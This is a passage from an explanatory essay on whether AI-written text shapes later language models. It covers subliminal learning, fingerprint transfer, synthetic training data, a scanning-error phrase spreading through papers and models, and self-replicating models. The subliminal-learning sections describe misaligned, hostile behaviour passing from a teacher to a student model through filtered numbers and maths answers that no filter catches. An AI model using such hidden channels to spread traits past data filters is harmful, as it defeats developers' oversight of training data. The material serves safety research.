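The three models also differed in size and developer, and every model's writing has its own quirks. But the classifier was trained without any model output, so those quirks could improve its accuracy only if they happened to resemble the right corpus. It had to rely on features of the corpora that had reappeared in the models' writing. The researchers drew each model's starting tokens from the openings of passages in its own corpus, which helped the classifier a little, but one token could hardly account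 for such high accuracy.

Models can pick up another model's style in the same way. Mansour and Heckel trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. A strong classifier could tell the two models' answers apart 97% of the time before the training and 80% of the time after it. There is therefore strong evidence that wording and layout pass from training text to a model. This evidence doesn't measure accuracy, because a classifier can recognise a corpus without checking its claims.

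### Behaviour that passes through numbers

A filter can remove a trait only if it can detect it in the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can get past a filter. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

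Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and call the two models teacher and student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls more often may have picked up only the concept of an owl, not a preference for owls.

Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes the model behave badly in general, and used it as the teacher. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. Training on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect (about 8%, against less than 1%), even after the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of bad behaviour.

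The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student were different models. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues prove that a shared starting point is enough to produce the effect, and a simplified case shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

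Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, in rare cases, at right angles to that direction. This holds even if the outputs are only numbers. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, so its step could point in any direction relative to Δ.

### Text from many different models

The limit matters because AI-written web pages come from many chatbots with different starting points, and a developer who pretrains a new model normally starts from random parameters. In that case, the proof gives no reason to expect the new model to move towards any of those chatbots.

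Later experiments show that the limit isn't absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists from teacher models that favoured an animal. They counted how often a student came to favour that animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
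|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was much weaker. In Pythia, the largest effects across models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

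Other tests of transfer between different models found little or no effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that after training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher's skill at counting letters partly passed to another copy of the same model through answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers showed no measurable gain.

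Even between copies of one model, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none, close to the 9% for a model without this training. The effect also vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all parameters, though only in a very small model. Pretraining adjusts every parameter, so this disagreement is relevant to whether subliminal learning could happen during pretraining.

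Subliminal learning may matter for web text for two reasons. First, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites studies in which a teacher's influence reached other model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers, and web pages are mostly ordinary language. Tang and colleagues note that language can also carry more meaning, so some of that influence may be less hidden than it looks. Second, they found that part of the signal can be very simple. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that scores pages one at a time wouldn't detect a small shift in how common certain words are across millions of pages.

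Nobody in these studies pretrained a model on mixed web text and found that it had picked up another model's hidden traits. There is good evidence that behaviour can pass invisibly between copies of a model, but only weak evidence that this happens through the open web. The risk is probably greater when a company trains a new version of a model on output from an earlier version with the same starting point.

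### Facts and errors

A model can also learn the claims in its training text. Errors clearly pass from training data to a model when the task is narrow and every example is of the same kind, as in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment.

For general knowledge, the evidence is less direct. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large corpus built at the chip company Nvidia. Models trained on only the best-rated part of the corpus answered 59% of the questions in the MMLU knowledge test correctly, against 53% for models trained on all of it. But nearly half of the best-rated part consisted of question-and-answer pairs written by a language model, so the gain may come from practice with the form of the test.

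None of the work cited here follows a particular false claim from web pages, through the filters, to a later chatbot's answers. Researchers could do this by training two models on corpora that differ only in how many pages blame overwatering for yellow leaves, then asking both models why a tomato plant's leaves are turning yellow. There is moderate evidence that the overall accuracy of a corpus affects a model, but little that any single error common on the web carries over.

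### Dilution

One content farm's pages are a tiny part of a corpus with trillions of tokens. Mansour and Heckel's work suggests that this dilutes a trait but doesn't remove it. They again generated text from one random token, using two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, code, Wikipedia and web pages. A classifier then sorted the passages by source, and for most sources the share was close to that in the training mixture. If a source made up 5% of the corpus, roughly 5% of such text would therefore resemble it.

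When someone asks a chatbot a question, most of the training corpus is irrelevant to the answer. Suppose that the 3.15 billion web documents in *Olmo 3*'s training mix included 1,000 pages about yellow tomato leaves, and that one farm had written 200 of them. The farm's pages would be about one in 16 million of all the documents but one in five on that subject. Dilution should therefore protect a model's general style much better than its answers to obscure questions. However, a model may not learn a claim at all if the claim appears too rarely in its training data. The experiment with mixtures tested large sources rather than rare claims.

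### How much post-training overrides

Developers use post-training to replace much of the behaviour that a model picks up from the web. Mansour and Heckel tested how much of the fingerprint survives it, using versions of Falcon-7B and DCLM-7B further trained to follow instructions. A classifier matched 97.4% of passages to the right corpus before this training and 89.1% after it. Its error rate roughly quadrupled, but most of the fingerprint remained. DCLM's blank lines make the two corpora easy to tell apart, and the models wrote the passages from a single token, which post-training doesn't prepare a chatbot to do. Ordinary answers may therefore retain less of the fingerprint.

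*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of how pretraining text portrays AI systems, which is a visible trait instead of a hidden one. Models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI scored better on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They still scored better after post-training than models given the same kind of post-training without the extra text. This is the best evidence here that behaviour described in a corpus can outlast post-training. However, the researchers added the text deliberately, so the result doesn't establish that the amounts and kinds of AI text that survive on the web would have a noticeable effect.

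### Text that developers make themselves

Developers also use language models to write training text. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic. Mistral NeMo 12B, a mid-sized model, rewrote low-rated web pages in the style of Wikipedia. It turned the highest-rated pages into five kinds of text, including condensed versions, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs.

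*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of training and reports that several recent models used hundreds of billions of tokens of it. Because these figures are token counts rather than shares of the training data, it is hard to tell how typical Nemotron-CC's 30% is.

A sceptic could argue that decisions like these affect the next model far more than selection on the web does. A page's original wording hardly matters if a developer has it rewritten. Niklaus and colleagues found that the rewriting instructions affected benchmark scores more than anything else they varied. Models averaged 15.3 when half their training text was pages rewritten as mathematics problems, but 11.8 when that half was textbook-style extracts from the same source. The quality of the source pages made little difference,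 as long as the other half of the training text was good. Post-training then rewards the behaviour the company wants. Developers can also test the resulting model and change how they train it, whereas nobody coordinates the small biases of readers, search engines and crawlers.

But the rewriting starts from pages that have already survived selection. Su and colleagues instructed the model to preserve factual information, and a model that follows this instruction will preserve mistakes too. If a highly rated page gives the wrong cause for yellow leaves, the corpus may contain the original and five reworded versions, all made after the removal of duplicates. Their token counts imply that rewriting greatly increased the influence of the quality classifiers:

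| Classifiers' rating of the source page | Share of the original web text | Share once rewritten text is included |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 33% |
| Three middle ratings | 78% | 55% |
| Low | 9% | 12% |

Those classifiers had learned from language models' scores, chatbot-written answers and popular Reddit posts, so the developers' decision both amplified earlier selection and added to it. Niklaus and colleagues' results also partly support this reply, because the choice of ordinary web text for the other half of the mixture mattered substantially.

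The sceptic is probably right about wording, which rewriting replaces and post-training reshapes. The argument is much weaker for facts, since the rewriting model is supposed to preserve them. Whether behaviour reappears depends a lot on what developers check. They can correct a chatbot that insults people in their tests, but they won't notice from a benchmark average that a chatbot agrees slightly too readily with worried users.

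## Whether AI-written text forms a Darwinian population

If traits pass from a corpus to the next model, small advantages might build up over many generations, as they do in living things. Text could then become more likely to enter training corpora without anyone planning it. Philosophers of biology call a set of things that can change in this way a Darwinian population.

Selection alone isn't enough to make AI-written text a Darwinian population. Suppose again that 20% of a chatbot's answers are catchy and that catchy answers are three times as likely as others to survive. Catchy answers then make up 43% of the survivors. If the next model learned from those survivors to write catchy answers 43% of the time, the same survival advantage would raise the share among survivors to 69% in the second round and 87% in the third. But if each new model wrote catchy answers 20% of the time regardless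 of its training data, the share among survivors would be 43% in every round.

### Conditions for evolution

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their traits.
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences are heritable, so the offspring of successful individuals tend to be successful too.

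Lewontin doesn't specify how inheritance works, and he accepts that it could be cultural. The individuals also needn't compete for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up a growing share. Individuals don't have to copy themselves either. Lewontin describes experiments in which RNA molecules evolved in a test tube while an enzyme copied them. So text could form a Darwinian population even though it depends on people and machines to copy it.

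In 1980, the philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles in selection, the replicator and the interactor. A replicator is what gets passed on in copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and whose success or failure affects which replicators leave more copies. In animals, genes are the replicators and the animal is usually the interactor. A web page is an interactor because a filter keeps or drops the whole page. A phrase or claim that people or models repeat elsewhere could be a replicator.

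Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one, and proposes new versions of it. In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Five of the things he considers are useful for text:

- Fidelity of heredity: how closely offspring resemble their parents.
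- Abundance of variation: how much the members of the population differ.
- Continuity: whether similar members have similar success, so that small improvements pay off one at a time.
- Competition: whether one member's success reduces another's.
- Dependence on intrinsic character: how far differences in reproduction come from the members' own features and not from their situation.

A gardening page may survive because of its own character, such as clear writing, or because of its situation, such as an owner who forgot to cancel her hosting plan. Populations that score highly on all five criteria can produce complex adaptations, while those with low scores may change without becoming better at anything.

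### What the members of the population would be

One has to decide what to count before scoring AI-written text. The scores below are judgements based on evidence about each selection step, since nobody has measured these properties directly.

| Unit | Fidelity of heredity | Variation | Continuity | Competition | Own character matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
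| Phrase | High | Low | Unknown | Low | Low |
| Claim | Medium | Medium | Unknown | Medium | Low to medium |
| Style | High | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Model | High between versions, low between companies | Low | Unknown | High | Medium |

Documents vary widely, and they compete directly when developers keep one of several near-copies and remove the rest. But most leave no offspring. A page about tomatoes may change the next model very slightly, though no later page descends from it in particular. The exceptions are pages that somebody rewrites directly, such as the articles that content farms paraphrase or the highly rated pages that Nvidia's developers turned into five kinds of synthetic text.

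People and models can repeat a phrase word for word, and researchers can trace it if it is rare enough. But filters score whole pages, so a phrase mostly survives or disappears with the text around it. A claim can survive rewording, which lets it get past MinHash deduplication. What the claim says can matter to readers, but it hardly matters to a filter that doesn't check facts.

Style scores best. Models inherit it from their training corpora, as Mansour and Heckel found, and quality classifiers respond to it, so they probably rate a slightly tidier page slightly higher. But style makes more sense as a trait of documents than as a member of a population, because one can measure how common a style is but not count its offspring.

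Models do have identifiable parents when a company builds a new version from an old one. But there are few models, engineers design many of the differences between them, and a model's success depends partly on its owner's money and marketing.

Variation and competition therefore occur among documents, while heredity occurs mostly through phrases and claims. Hull's two roles allow for this split, but they are tied together much more closely in animals. An animal's genes can't normally move to another animal, whereas people can repeat a claim without the rest of its page. An otherwise excellent page can also help a false claim survive.

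### A phrase that began as a scanning error

No laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Software that digitised the papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* credits this idea to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud. He found a 1959 article with "vegetative" in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

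The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of an unrelated mistake. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete, to find out which models had learned the phrase. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained it. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. The researchers concluded from what is known about the models' training data that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that many companies train on that archive, which could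 explain why their models make the same mistake.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, which had become more common in the 2020s. Fraud investigators treat it as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had written the phrase into a text that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised.

The phrase meets the heredity condition well. Models reproduced it with its mistake intact, and GPT-3 is unlikely to have invented the same nonsense independently. It meets the variation condition much less well, since the main difference among the copies is that some papers have "microscope" instead of "microscopy". Selection can have little effect when all the variants are almost the same.

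It is also unclear whether the phrase spread because of its own character. Its technical sound may have helped it past reviewers. When it appeared in a 2024 Elsevier paper, the publisher at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used the supposed technique to study bacterial cellulose. But the phrase may have reached Common Crawl only because the scientific papers containing it stayed online.

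Once people recognised the phrase, it put the papers containing it at a disadvantage. Springer Nature retracted one, though it cited wider problems with the paper. MDPI changed the phrase in another to "scanning electron microscopy", and Elsevier eventually issued a correction too. An automated screening tool now searches 130 million articles a week for such phrases. Lewontin describes a similar conflict in a mould, where a defective component multiplies faster than the normal one inside cells but kills any mould that has only the defective kind.

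This lineage began with a digitisation error, so it shows that models can pass on an error, but not that AI-written text can start a lineage. The later links are also uncertain. GPT-3 could have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers instead of the scans. Some of the papers from the 2020s may repeat the translation mistake without a chatbot being involved, particularly as most of those Magazinov found had authors from Iran. If so, the 22 papers don't all belong to one lineage.

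News coverage has since added more copies of the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues note that filtering out every page with the phrase would also remove their own article. If the next models learn from such articles that the phrase is a mistake, it could become less common in chatbots' answers even while becoming more common in training data.

### A word that spread between AI agents

The microscopy phrase hardly changed as it spread, while a word that became popular on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, gained new uses. Lewis (2026) examined 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days in *Autoreflection*.

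On 29 January 2026, AI-Noon, an agent that assisted a Muslim household in Singapore, brought up the isnad. This is the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check to decide whether a hadith, a report about the Prophet Muhammad, is authentic. Another agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to computer security, as a record of who had written and checked a script. A third, Kindred_Stardust, credited eudaemon_0 with the idea, extended it to agents' memory files, and asked how an agent could know that nobody had tampered with them.

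Other agents used the word, a term for keeping track of sources, in 4,618 posts and comments, about 0.2% of the total. Of these, 69% named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. The rest named eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon, who had introduced the word. Lewis cautions that naming an agent isn't the same as crediting it, so these figures are only a rough guide to who learned the word from whom.

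This case has both heredity and variation, and some new uses of the word build on earlier ones. The word also spread much faster than text does through the training-data loop, sometimes within hours. Deployed models don't learn from use, so it spread through posts that agents read and files that they saved.

It isn't clear, though, that the word spread because of its own character. During those days, eudaemon_0 posted a comment every two and a half minutes on average, which might have made almost any favourite word common. The models presumably knew the word from their training, so one mention may have been enough to bring out similar ideas in many agents. In a reply to AI-Noon, eudaemon_0 made a related point about agents that all run on the same model, saying that if every narrator in a chain is the same scholar with the same methods, extra narrators lengthen the chain but add no corroboration.

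### Whether blended text has parents

Nobody can reconstruct even this much ancestry for most AI-written text. A chatbot's answer about yellow leaves draws on patterns from an enormous number of pages and may not resemble any one of them more than the others. Nettle points out that living things have clear, one-way lines of ancestry and descent. He adds that one can always define "Darwinian" loosely enough to include culture, so it is better to ask whether the comparison is useful.

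Blending can also reduce the variation that selection needs. If each new text were the average of two older ones picked at random, the variance in traits across texts would halve every generation. If each were the average of 100, the variance would fall to a hundredth each generation. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this kind of problem against Darwin in 1867, before biologists understood that genes don't blend.

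But language models don't have to blend claims. If 60% of pages blame overwatering and 40% blame poor soil, a model that has learned these proportions can give each answer about as often as the pages do, instead of blaming slightly too much water in slightly poor soil. Both claims can survive even though no answer has a single page as its parent. Ferbach and colleagues derived a replicator equation that makes use of this by tracking how common each type of text is.

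Cultural attraction, in which people's changes converge on the same result, raises a different difficulty. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three kinds of model of culture, each a special case of the one before. Evolutionary models describe how the frequencies of different types change over time. In selectional models, differences in reproduction cause the change, and in replicative models the items are also copied. Claidière and colleagues think selectional models have been productive but leave out how people reconstruct what they learn. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that convergence can be enough to produce and maintain a culture.

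If a thousand chatbot answers all recommend less water, each model may have arrived at that advice independently, so the agreement doesn't prove that any answer descends from another. A better test of descent would be to change the supposed parent and see whether the offspring change with it.

Attraction also limits the effect of selection. Suppose a population contains many gardeners like those in the earlier chain, whose shared prior gave overwatering an 80% chance of being the usual cause. Suppose also that those who blame poor soil are twice as likely to pass their story on. The share who blame overwatering falls from 80% but settles at about 61%, because learners reconstruct their beliefs and the shared prior pulls each new learner back towards overwatering. If learners copied beliefs exactly, the odds of blaming overwatering would halve in every round, and that belief would eventually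 vanish.

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to this kind of objection in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). They argued that selection needs offspring to resemble their parents, but doesn't need exact copies. If there are several strong attractors, learners end up at one or another, and selection can affect which one becomes common. In the gardeners' case, selection still changed the balance between the two causes.

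Henrich and Boyd also argued that a population can preserve a belief accurately even when individual learners make many mistakes. Suppose gardeners misremember how many days to leave between waterings, and their errors are random and typically one day. A learner who averages the advice of 100 of them will typically be off by only a tenth of a day. A belief learned from many sources has no single identifiable parent, but learning this way helps the population keep its knowledge. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* likewise describes how a person can inherit a social norm by learning from several "cultural parents".

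A language model is an extreme version of such a learner. The reply is a good defence of heredity for claims and styles, because their frequencies in a corpus can carry over to a model's output. It is a weaker defence for documents, because one document's success has almost no effect on any particular later document. Averaging also corrects only random errors, so if every source is a little too cheerful, the average will be too.

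### Language models that do evolve

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a system that satisfies Lewontin's conditions much more clearly. Each tiny language model in it has a genome, a text of a few thousand characters that is both the program that builds and trains the model and the data the model is trained on. When Hintze's software gives the trained model a set prompt, the model writes out the genome again, and any sampling errors become mutations. In one model's genome, "ever" became "evs." in a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs, and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited the mistake.

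Hintze then started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that copied itself badly. Each model had the same amount of computation, and whatever it didn't use for training went towards producing offspring. After 16 generations, the average share of a model's offspring that were exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Every working model in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, one that widened the network and one that raised its learning rate.

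The result depended on the selection criterion. In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how fast they replicated. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In three further experiments, Hintze followed a single line of descent instead of a population and gave the genomes something extra to carry.

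| What the genome carried | Did selection act on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game of catching falling blocks | Yes | They were perfect by step 107 |
| A short story of 2,141 characters | No | It shrank to 1,282 characters by step 300 and drifted in meaning |
| 100 facts | No | 26 changed in 300 steps, and the model then answered 84 of the 100 questions |

The facts are the closest parallel to accuracy in web text. The parts of the genome that trained the next model had to be copied accurately, but an error about the capital of France didn't affect how many offspring a model had, so errors of that kind stayed.

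Hintze also tried to copy a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by training a new network on text the original wrote. After 2 billion tokens, the new model reproduced the original's genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its advantage over guessing on benchmarks. It learned least about the kinds of text that the original seldom wrote without prompting. So even with a single known parent, the new model inherited short instructions much better than general knowledge.

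Web text lacks several things that made evolution possible in the small models. Each small model had one parent and was subject to the same rules as its competitors, and changes to its genome directly affected how well it reproduced. A page about tomatoes contains no instructions for making the next page. Whether its advice spreads depends on who reads it, which sites link to it, and what else the next model is trained on. Developers also change their filters from one corpus to the next, so a trait that helps a page this year may not help later pages.

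There have also been few generations. Even if a new chatbot had learned from the previous one's web text every six months since late 2022, there would have been only about eight generations, half as many as in Hintze's population. Agents that read one another's posts could go through many more generations in a day.

The web text most like Hintze's genomes is a message containing a request to copy it, because changes to its wording can directly affect how often it is repeated. Some of the messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred were of this kind.
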